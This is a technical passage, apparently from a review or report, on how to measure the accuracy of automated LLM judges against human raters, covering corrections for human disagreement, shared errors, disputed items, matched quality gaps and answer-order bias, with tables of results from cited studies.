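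In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared how five automated judges and three people rated answers in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the requirements of its task, the ratings of two people had a correlation of 0.474 on average. The automated judges had a lower correlation with a single person, 0.418, but a higher one, 0.519, with the mean of all three people's ratings.

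Adding automated judges is a poor substitute for adding people. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models label sentences, for example by deciding whether one follows from another, and compared the mix of labels from the models with the mix from people. Depending on the task, the 32 models together came about as close to the human mix as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would.

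### Correcting for human error

For two people who are each right with probability p, the agreement formula reduces to p² + (1 − p)². Their accuracy therefore follows from their agreement rate, a, with ties excluded:

p = ½ + ½√(2a − 1)

When a is 0.58, the square root is 0.4, so each person is right on 70% of pairs. The automated judge's accuracy, q, then follows from its own agreement rate with people, b:

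q = ½ + ½(2b − 1)/(2p − 1)

If the judge also agrees with people on 58% of pairs, q is 70%, and if it agrees on 64%, q is 85%. A flawless judge would agree with these people on 70% of pairs, so a rate reliably above 70% means at least one of the assumptions is false.

The correction magnifies sampling error. With 400 pairs, a measured agreement of 58% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the human judges' accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 75%.

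The formulas assume that one answer in each pair really is better, that the people are equally accurate, that every pair is equally hard, and that all errors are independent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general correction for labels of "correct" and "incorrect". It allows people to mark correct answers as incorrect at a different rate than they mark incorrect answers as correct, but it still requires the judge's errors to be independent of the people's.

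The formula's estimate is only slightly off when the two people differ in accuracy. If one is right on 80% of pairs and the other on 63%, they also agree on about 58%. A judge that is right on 70% of pairs would agree with them on 59% on average, and the formula would give its accuracy as 72%.

Differences in difficulty between pairs matter more. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on a quarter of the pairs and guess on the rest. Two people still agree on 58% of pairs. Their true accuracy is 60%, but the formula gives 70%. An automated judge that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of pair would agree with them on 54%, and the formula would put its accuracy at 60%. The correction would rank the people above the judge even though the judge is more accurate. Applying the correction separately to pairs with similar quality gaps reduces this error, but people and automated judges may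 also find different pairs hard.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to ratings of the news summaries that Narayanan used, predicting each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion. Where the experts' ratings strayed far from the predictions, the automated judges' ratings often did not. The two groups' deviations from the predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.09, although their estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.69.

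### Errors that judges share

Even weak correlations between errors change the result considerably. In every row of this table, two people agree on 58% of pairs, and the automated judge agrees with each person on 58% too.

| Errors with a correlation of 0.1 | Each person's accuracy | Automated judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Between people only | 63% | 81% |
| Between the automated judge and each person only | 70% | 59% |
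| Between all of them | 63% | 63% |

The correction underrates the automated judge when people share a mistaken preference that the judge lacks, and overrates it when the judge has picked up errors that people make separately. At a correlation of 0.16, two people who are right only half the time would still agree on 58% of pairs.

Finding out which row applies requires both agreement rates and some pairs with a known better answer, such as a program that passes its tests and one that fails them.

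### When an automated judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 81%. This result helped to establish automated judging. Taken at face value, the correction would imply that GPT-4 was right on 94% of pairs and a person on 89%.

GPT-4's 4-point lead is uncertain, however, because it is based on 859 and 479 votes and is about the size of its margin of error. When ties count as a third verdict, GPT-4 leads by 66% to 63% on the opening questions and trails by 66% to 67% on the follow-up questions. The figure without ties also leaves out GPT-4's verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, while no similar filter removed people's inconsistent votes.

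Even if an automated judge reliably agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, that would not show that it judges better. Suppose each person independently picks the longer answer 70% of the time, whatever its quality. Two people then agree on 58% of pairs, while an automated judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with each of them on 70%, because it applies their bias consistently. The correction would put this judge's accuracy at 100%, although its verdicts don't depend on quality.

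*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* separates consistency from correctness using 23 pairs of systems where people clearly preferred one. Samples of 25 verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably favoured the preferred system in 22 pairs, while samples of 25 human votes did so in only 15, so Haiku's verdicts were less noisy than individual human votes. But Claude Opus failed to reproduce the human preference in 8 pairs at any sample size tested, and another automated judge, Luna, failed in 16. Collecting more verdicts from a judge like Luna would mostly confirm that it disagrees with people.

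A fair comparison can support the more modest claim that an automated judge is about as good as one more person from the same panel. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automated judge rated 168 images. The average kappa between two people was 0.53, and the judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58. Its kappa with the majority was 0.73, but that doesn't show whether the judge is better than a person, because no panel member was scored against the same majority.

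### Items that people dispute

In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) sorted items by how much people agreed on them. In one dataset, five people had labelled how two sentences were related. Across all items, the human labels had an alpha of 0.70 with each other, and Claude 3 Sonnet's labels had an alpha of 0.72 with the human majority. On the 58% of items where people were unanimous, Claude's alpha was 0.83 and the human alpha was 1.00. On the most disputed items, Claude's was 0.37 and the human alpha was 0.04. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that Claude's apparent equality with people came largely from noisy human labels.

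They found a similar pattern in Zheng and colleagues' chatbot comparisons that had at least three human votes. In one matchup, voters split on 18 pairs. On those pairs, alpha was −0.04 among the voters and 0.36 between GPT-4 and the majority. GPT-4 disagreed with the voters on 15% of the 26 unanimous pairs.

Part of this pattern comes from how the pairs are selected. If an analyst keeps only the pairs on which two people chose different answers, those two people agree with each other on none of them. Any other verdict, even a coin toss, matches one of the two people on every pair, so it agrees with them 50% of the time on average. Elangovan and colleagues showed by simulation that this effect can make a random labeller seem to outperform people.

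*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* takes up a question their analysis left open, which is how well a person would do in the automated judge's place. It reanalyses ratings from three software-engineering benchmarks:

- 1,163 summaries of code, each with ratings from three people for content, conciseness and fluency
- 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code, which six people rated for how well they described what had changed and why
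- 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability

For each benchmark, the researchers took the automated judge that had performed best in the original study. They grouped items by how much people agreed, then compared the judge's ratings with the median human rating. They also compared each person's ratings with the median of the other people's ratings. The table gives the alphas for two of the criteria.

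| Items | Judge with median rating | People with each other | Held-out person with median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages ("why"), all 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages ("why"), 200 most disputed | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Java summaries (content), all 594 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Java summaries (content), 23 most disputed | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Python summaries (content), all 569 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
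| Python summaries (content), 68 most disputed | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

On the disputed commit messages, GPT-4 seems to agree with human judges more than they agree with each other, by 0.63 to 0.40. Most of that lead came from comparing GPT-4 with the judges' median but comparing people with other individuals. When agreement is measured against a held-out person, the lead shrinks to 0.06, which is not statistically significant. The researchers also used three people to select the disputed messages and the other three to measure agreement, which reduced the lead to 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07 when they compared it with people one at a time.

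On the disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still leads a held-out person by 0.43. To test what this lead means, the researchers put a person in the judge's role and counted summaries as disputed when the other two raters disagreed about them. That person led by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Choosing items because two people disagree about them is therefore enough to make a third person look better, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence of better judgment.

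Across all items, the automated judges scored lower than the held-out person on every criterion, though the gap on readability was not significant. Selecting items on which people were unanimous can also exaggerate the gap, because human agreement on those items is perfect by definition. When the researchers grouped commit messages without using the held-out person's rating, human agreement on the clearest ones fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4 still scored significantly lower.

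Newer models did not consistently beat the original judge. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several AI agents each did better than it on at most four of nine comparisons. The two multi-agent systems did match the held-out person on readability, where people agreed least.

These results come from small panels rating single items, so they may not hold exactly for pairwise choices. But the controls are easy to copy. With four votes per pair, an analyst can use two to find the disputed pairs and the other two to measure how often people agree on them.

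### Noisy people and people who value something else

Low agreement between people may mean that they judge inconsistently or that they want different things. In the example of a 70% preference for longer answers, each person might pick the shorter answer at random 30% of the time, or three people in ten might always prefer it. Two people would agree on 58% of pairs in either case. Asking the same people about the same pairs again distinguishes the two cases, provided they don't remember their first votes. People whose choices vary at random would repeat their verdicts 58% of the time, while people with fixed preferences would repeat them every time.

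Whole panels can differ in the same way, as Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers did. Depending on the criterion, the automated judge's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Both panels were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the gap. On coherence, the experts' average rating had an estimated reliability of 0.79, meaning that it should correlate at 0.79 with the average from another panel of the same kind. The crowdworkers' reliability was 0.83. The two panels' averages should have correlated at about √(0.79 × 0.83), or 0.81, if both panels had measured the same quality, but they correlated at only 0.04.

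Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on remains unidentified. Their ratings barely tracked the length of a summary, and the source article explained 11–16% of the variation, where chance would give about 6%. Differences between the 16 systems explained about 1%, no more than chance would, compared with 18–34% for the experts, so the crowdworkers' ratings could not have produced a meaningful ranking of the systems. Narayanan concludes that the two panels are not interchangeable, but does not conclude that the experts were right.

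A similar check works for pairwise votes. If two people from panel A agree at rate a and two from panel B at rate b, and both panels perceive the same quality gaps, a person from A and a person from B should agree at a rate of

½ + ½√((2a − 1)(2b − 1))

If judges agree on 80% of pairs within one panel and 70% within the other, the expected agreement between the panels is 74%. A rate of 55% would suggest that the panels value different things, although it could also mean that they found different pairs hard.

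Automated judges can serve as one of the panels. For the linguistic quality of answers in Indian languages, Mukherjee and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.356 between two automated judges and 0.357 between two people, but only 0.207 between an automated judge and a person. If they had all perceived the same quality, the last figure should have been about 0.36. On whether an answer met its task's requirements, which is easier to verify, the correlation between an automated judge and a person was 0.418, when it should have been about 0.50. The automated judges therefore share something that people don't, especially on the more subjective criterion. The correlations can't show whether the automated judges have a different taste from people or miss the same things as each other.

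Vague instructions can also keep agreement low. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team classified 90 items from astronomy abstracts, using written decision procedures and worked examples. Their kappa was 0.17, while two leading language models reached 0.60 with each other. The paper proposes using fewer categories with conditions that people can check, and measuring human agreement before scoring any judge against the labels.

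Collecting more votes on each pair helps only if people disagree because of noise. When they want different things, a larger panel only measures the majority's preference more precisely. Mixing different groups of people also obscures what an automated judge does well. For the larger automated judges that Cong and colleagues tested, the rank correlation with human estimates of quality was 0.41 when experts and crowdworkers were pooled, and 0.69 with the experts alone.

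## Testing whether better outputs are harder to judge at the same gap

Smaller quality gaps and noisy human votes can lower agreement without any change in the automated judge. But the judge may also become less sensitive as answers improve, and so need a wider gap to reach the same accuracy. Testing this requires holding the gap constant and varying only the level of quality.

### The matched-gap test

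The analyst collects two sets of answer pairs on the same prompts. Two weaker systems write the weak–weak pairs, and two stronger systems write the strong–strong pairs. The analyst then matches each strong–strong pair with a weak–weak pair that has about the same gap, drops any pair without a match, and compares the judge's accuracy on the two sets. If the judge were equally accurate on both, the mix of gaps would explain any overall fall in accuracy. If it were less accurate on the strong–strong pairs, it would be less sensitive there or more affected by a bias.

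Pairs with medium gaps are the most informative. If the judge's noise doubles on better answers, its accuracy falls from 84% to 69% at a gap of 1 and from 98% to 84% at a gap of 2, but only from 69% to 60% at a gap of 0.5. About 120 pairs in each set give an 80% chance of detecting the fall at a gap of 1. If the noise rises by only a quarter, accuracy at that gap falls by 5 points, and more than 800 pairs in each set are needed for the same chance of detecting it.

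The safest way to match gaps is to build them into the answers. An analyst could use checklists of five requirements, like those of Usami and colleagues, to compare pairs whose answers meet one and two requirements with pairs whose answers meet four and five.

### Matching on human votes

Human vote shares measure the gap between two answers relative to the noise in human judgments, which may grow as answers improve. Suppose this noise is 1 for weak answers and 2 for strong ones. A pair on which 84% of people prefer the same answer then has a gap of 1 if the answers are weak and 2 if they are strong. An analyst who matches pairs on vote share will treat these gaps as equal. If the automated judge's noise also doubles, its accuracy is 84% on both pairs, and the test doesn't detect that the judge has become noisier. If its noise stays at 1, its accuracy rises from 84% to 98%, and the judge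 seems to improve even though its noise hasn't changed.

Matching on votes therefore tests whether the automated judge loses sensitivity faster than people do. That may be all a developer needs to know, but it doesn't show whether better answers are harder to judge.

Having only a few votes per pair causes a different error. Suppose 80% of the weak–weak pairs have a gap of 2 and the rest have a gap of 0, while the strong–strong pairs have the opposite mix. Three people vote on each pair, and the analyst keeps only the unanimous pairs, hoping to compare only those with large gaps. But three people will agree by chance on a quarter of the pairs with no gap. Those pairs make up 6% of the unanimous weak–weak pairs and 52% of the unanimous strong–strong pairs. An automated judge with a constant noise of 1 would agree with the voters on 95% of the unanimous weak–weak pairs and 73% of the unanimous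 strong–strong pairs. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the judge is much less sensitive on strong outputs, when its noise is the same for both groups.

More votes per pair reduce this error. They don't fix the problem of the changing unit, which requires an outside measure of quality.

### Judges trained on weaker answers

Developers often train a language model specifically to judge, using example verdicts on answers from existing systems. Newer systems may make different mistakes that the judge may not have learned to spot.

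*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets with known answers, one of olympiad-style mathematics problems and one of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, the four weaker models were right in 17–26% of attempts and the five stronger ones in 42–50%. Each pair to be judged contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

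The researchers then trained three base models as judges, using pairs from either the weaker or the stronger group. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate correct judgments; direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to prefer correct judgments to incorrect ones; and a combination of the two. The table gives percentage-point differences in accuracy on new mathematics questions, using an accuracy measure that accounts for order bias.

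| Judge and training method | Trained on weaker models: accuracy on strong pairs minus weak pairs | Trained on stronger models: accuracy on strong pairs minus weak pairs | Gain on strong pairs from training on stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +1.3 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +1.7 | +4.0 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
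| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +2.0 | +4.3 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +2.0 | +7.6 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +3.4 | +4.4 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +2.6 | +5.9 |

All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 3.6 points on average. Training on the stronger models' answers rather than the weaker models' raised accuracy on the stronger models' answers in every case, by 4.1 points on average. Results were similar on the multiple-choice questions.

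Eight of the nine judges trained on better answers were more accurate on strong pairs than on weak ones, which would be unexpected if better answers were simply harder to judge. Averaged over both kinds of training, accuracy was only about 1 point lower on strong pairs, but about 2.6 points lower when judges were tested on a different kind of answer from the kind they were trained on. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliar answers.

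The design only partly controls for the gap. Every pair contains a right and a wrong answer, so the gap in correctness is always the same, and using one model for both answers removes differences in style between systems. But the wrong answers may differ in how wrong they are. A stronger model might make one error in an otherwise sound solution, while a weaker model might go wrong from the start. The questions may also differ from model to model, because a model that always solves an easy problem never produces the wrong answer needed to form a pair.

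When Singh and colleagues trained the DPO judges further on the stronger models' answers, the judges' shortfall on strong pairs shrank from 5.5 to 2.9 points for Llama, from 1.6 to 0.4 for Ministral, and from 3.2 to 0.8 for Mistral. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, by up to 10 points. A team that changes its prompts and its systems at the same time could easily blame better answers for a loss that the new prompts caused.

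Some trained judges keep up with newer systems. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote on them. Arena trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score, on votes cast up to the end of April 2026. The reward model's ranking of models released after that date had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart on Arena's scale, the reward model put the higher-rated one ahead over 90% of the time. Ten points is a small lead, equivalent to winning about 51.4% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale.

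These figures describe systems, and each system's score combines many verdicts, so a judge could be very noisy on individual pairs and still rank systems well. The new models also appeared within a few months of the reward model's training data, so their answers may have resembled that data more than the strong pairs resembled the weak pairs used to train the other judges.

### Tasks beyond the judge's ability

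A prompted judge, which has not been trained to judge, may fail for a different reason. If it can solve the problem itself, it can check both answers against its own solution. If it can't, it has to rely on signs such as fluency and confidence, which may expose a weak model's mistakes but not a strong model's. An analyst can test for this by having the judge answer each prompt, then comparing its accuracy on pairs from prompts it got right and pairs from prompts it got wrong. If the judge fails for this reason, the loss of accuracy should occur mainly in the second group, even when the gaps match.

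Stronger models tend to be better judges when there is a right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found correlations above 0.70 between models' accuracy at solving problems and at judging answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. If judges improve along with the systems they compare, better answers need not make judging less accurate. On problems they had got wrong, however, stronger models favoured their own answers more often than weaker models did. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, a presentation by one of the co-authors, likewise describes stronger models as better judges that lose more accuracy when they are wrong.

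General ability helps less on tasks with no answer to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark's 92 pairs use only judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart.

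The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Nearly all the other models scored within the margin of error of chance, about 10 points either way. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agent tasks. With only 92 pairs, the benchmark gives little basis for ranking the models.

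The human figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues got 77% by comparing each label with scores sampled from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller, leaving out ties. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Before the discussion, each researcher had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or about six minutes per proposal. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

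*TASTE* has no sets of weaker and stronger proposals, so it can't show whether better proposals are harder to judge. But it does show that an automated judge can perform near chance on pairs that an expert considers far apart in quality. Adding more such pairs to a test set would not restore the judge's agreement with people.

Fable 5's errors came partly from bias. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Random errors alone would leave its accuracy near 50%, although 18 pairs is a small sample. On same-prompt pairs, models often favoured the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, even though the instructions told them not to focus on this. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 also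 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

The researchers also found the task hard, agreeing with one another on only 53% of pairs before their discussions. According to the discussion transcripts, 17% of the disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, 23% from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would work, and 21% from different views on what makes a proposal good. A careful second reading might fix the misreadings, but it would not settle what the researchers value. These results matter to an analyst matching gaps because they show that votes on difficult material can be close to random even when the voters are experts.

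Other research suggests that models can assess expert work well. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of journal articles with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. This makes it harder to argue that expert material is generally beyond current models, but it doesn't contradict *TASTE*, because writing a useful review is a different skill from choosing between two strong pieces of work.

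### Weber's law as a hypothesis

Even a judge that understands both answers might find a fixed difference in quality harder to notice when both are good. Under Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 would need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200.

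For judging, the equivalent would be noise that grows in proportion to quality:

P(better answer) = Φ(gap / (k × level))

where "level" is the average quality of the two answers and k is a constant. Doubling the level while the gap stays the same would therefore have the same effect as doubling the judge's noise. Thurstone's three specimens, whose impressions became more spread out as the specimens improved, had noise of this kind.

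Weber's law may not apply to the quality of text. It needs a scale with a true zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack, since adding 100 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Counts have a true zero, but the law's prediction then depends on what is counted. If quality is the number of requirements an answer meets, the difference between eight and nine should be harder to notice than the difference between one and two. If it is the number of errors, better answers have lower counts, so one extra error should be easier to notice in a nearly perfect answer than in a poor one.

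An experiment could test both predictions by adding one requirement, or one error of the same severity, to answers at several levels of quality. Fitting a separate discrimination curve at each level would show whether the curves become flatter as quality rises. Mathur and colleagues' translation results showed no consistent trend with quality, but they can't replace this experiment because the gaps were not matched.

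### Chatbot votes in 2023 and 2026

Arena's votes seem to offer a direct comparison over time. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with 87% of non-tied votes on Chatbot Arena. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026), Arena found that voters agreed with a unanimous panel of twelve models on 60.6% of battles, the site's term for comparisons. But much more than the quality of the answers differs between the two figures:

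- The 2023 figure is for one judge, while the 2026 figure covers only battles on which twelve judges agreed. Leaving out the battles that divided the panel should raise agreement, because many of them are close pairs. The low figure is therefore more surprising than a fall for a single judge would be.
- The 2023 figure leaves out ties. If the 2026 figure counts tied votes as disagreements, ties could explain the whole fall. In the votes described in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, about 36% were ties or "both are bad". At that rate, agreement on 60.6% of all battles would be agreement on 94% of the battles with a winner.
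- The systems are better and probably closer together. Arena reports that obvious failures have become less common and differences in quality more subtle. It also shows its best models more often, which should produce more close pairs.
- The voters and their prompts have changed. By June 2026 the site had more than 10 million monthly users, and the company says that what people consider a good answer keeps changing.

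Even if the 60.6% excludes ties, it could have very different causes. A flawless panel would agree with voters at that rate if the average pair had a gap of about 0.27 units of human noise. A panel whose members share a taste that most voters lack could also agree at that rate, however large the gap. Agreement among twelve models is only weak evidence against a shared taste, because automated judges often make the same errors.

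Noise in human votes probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement on the site. Arena found that its reward model predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Random votes limit the accuracy of both, so the reward model's lead means the votes contain a consistent pattern that the prompted judges miss. Arena says these judges perform poorly when both models are strong and neither answer is clearly better. The pattern may be quality that the prompted judges fail to detect, or a preference for something like length or style that the reward model learned from the votes.

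The two figures show that an agreement rate from 2023 doesn't reliably predict agreement in 2026, but not that automated judges have become less sensitive. In a fairer comparison, the same automated judge and a group of current voters would judge samples of battles from both years, with the same rule for ties. The analyst could then compare pairs from each year that have similar gaps in quality, using enough new votes per pair to avoid mistaking chance for a large gap.

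## Measuring the effect of answer order

As answers get closer in quality, a bias such as favoring an answer for its position can determine more of an automated judge's verdicts, even if the judge is still as sensitive to differences in quality.

### Judging every pair in both orders

The analyst shows the judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and sorts the pairs into four groups:

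- the judge picks the same answer twice
- the judge picks the same position twice, so the winner changes with the order (a flip)
- the judge calls a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other
- the judge calls a tie in both orders

Usami and colleagues sorted verdicts this way for their 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Any winner in such a pair is a false preference, and the share of calls that name one is

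false-preference rate = same answer twice + same position twice + ½ × (tie in one order only)

where each term on the right is a share of the pairs. The last term is halved because only one of the two calls names a winner.

| Judge | False-preference rate | Same answer twice | Same position twice | Tie in one order | Ties in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
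| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

The two smaller models have almost the same false-preference rate, but Llama picked the same position in both orders on nearly every pair, while Qwen2.5-14B picked the same answer in both orders on 27. Position can't explain those 27. Something in the content may have influenced the choices, or they may be due to chance, since a judge choosing at random would also pick the same answer twice on about half the pairs. Qwen2.5-32B never picked the same answer twice. Swapping the answers mostly changed its verdict from a tie to a win or from a win to a tie.

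### Separating bias from noise

Noise alone also causes flips, but about half of those should favour the first position and half the second. With 100 flips, a split more uneven than about 60 to 40 is unlikely to be chance. If there are no ties, the judge picks the first position in a share of calls equal to

½ + (flips to first − flips to second) / (2 × number of pairs)

A flip rate above 50% is evidence of an order effect by itself. Suppose a judge picks one answer of a pair with probability p, whatever the order. Its verdict flips when the answers are swapped with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used this limit in *Who Judges Matters* to assess judges from four families of open models, which compared answers to 194 prompts. Gemma judges flipped on 78.8% of pairs and Yi judges on 53.4%, so noise alone can't explain either rate. A judge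 that ignored the content and picked the first position with probability q would flip on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, and Gemma's rate matches a q of 88%. Llama's 47.3% and Qwen's 42.1% could come from noise, a weaker pull towards one position, or both.

If the judge can also call ties, noise alone can make as many as 67% of verdicts inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs, which is above this limit. Qwen3-4B (44.4%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (25.3%) were below it.

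When the flip rate is below the limit, the analyst can repeat the calls in each order. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks a particular answer when it comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. With ties excluded,

disagreement between orders − disagreement within an order = (p₁ − p₂)²

When two answers are equally good, a judge with a first-position bias of 0.5 noise units picks the first answer 69% of the time and the second 31%. If it judges the pair twice, it contradicts itself 43% of the time when the order stays the same and 57% when the order is reversed. The square root of the difference between those two contradiction rates is 0.38, which equals the gap between 69% and 31%.

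In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare high-quality answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same question. For the median question, the rate was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, so verdicts were stable on most questions and split almost evenly on a few. But the order of the answers varied at random between repeats, so the 13.6% combines noise with any effect of order.

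If a judge always gives the same verdict when it sees a pair in the same order, every flip is an effect of order. Some flips may still favour the first position and others the second, so the analyst needs to compare the two kinds.

### Order effects on close pairs

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested order effects on closely matched pairs of answers, both written by GPT-3.5 to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the 80 pairs, favoured the first position on 30% and the second on 5%. That is 24 pairs against 4, which is too uneven to be noise.

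GPT-4's consistency rose when the two answers came from different models. It was 67.5% when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. Consistency also varied by kind of question and was 42% on writing and 86% on mathematics and coding.

The older Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of the GPT-3.5 pairs. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt reduced that to 11%, and the model then favoured the second answer on 29%. Part of its apparent order bias was therefore a preference for the label "Assistant A". An analyst who finds a strong order effect should check whether the labels are causing it.

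Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a much larger test, with 15 automated judges and more than 150,000 judgments. Order consistency again rose with the quality gap, but part of this pattern results from how they estimated the gap. They calculated each system's win rate from the judges' own verdicts, counting each flip as half a win, and used its distance from 50% as the gap. The estimated gap therefore can't exceed half the order consistency. For example, if a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, no system's win rate can be above 80%, even if that system is better every time.

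Brocai and Becker avoided this problem by taking the gaps from human ratings. They used 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays graded from 1 to 6. The table gives order consistency for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and the quarter with the largest. It also gives the share of all inconsistent pairs on which the judge favoured the first text.

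| Judge | Readings: closest quarter | Readings: farthest quarter | Readings: favoured first | Essays: closest quarter | Essays: farthest quarter | Essays: favoured first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 74% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 94% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 77% | 94% | 2% |
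| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 19% | 53% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 78% | 95% | 86% |

Every judge was more consistent on the pairs that were farthest apart, in both sets. GPT-5.4-mini's consistency rose from 66% to 96% on the readings. The texts were written by people rather than language models, so the exact figures may not carry over to chatbot answers.

The favoured position also changed with the task. GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts almost always favoured the first text when it judged readings, and the second when it judged essays. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

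The layout of the prompt can also change which position a judge favours. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 news articles. They placed the article before the summaries in one layout and after them in the other. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, picked whichever summary was shown first, in both orders, on 52% of pairs when the article came first, but on only 7% when it came last.

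The similarity of two texts is a poor guide to whether a verdict will flip. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, average similarity was 0.876 for summaries whose verdicts flipped and 0.868 for those whose verdicts held. The summaries were all so alike that their scores had little room to differ, but the result still shows why an analyst shouldn't substitute text similarity for a measured quality gap.

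### Repeatable judges that depend on order

Researchers sometimes check an automated judge by asking it the same question several times. This measures noise within one answer order, but a judge that always picks the first answer would still appear perfectly consistent.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgments with randomness turned off. Some answer pairs came from the chatbot answers that Zheng and colleagues had collected, and others from JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The table shows how often a single run matched the judge's most common verdict, and how often swapping the answers changed the verdict.

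| Judge | Chatbot answers: repeated verdict | Chatbot answers: changed on swapping | JudgeBench: repeated verdict | JudgeBench: changed on swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.4% | 12.2% | 94.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 11.4% | 96.6% | 10.5% |
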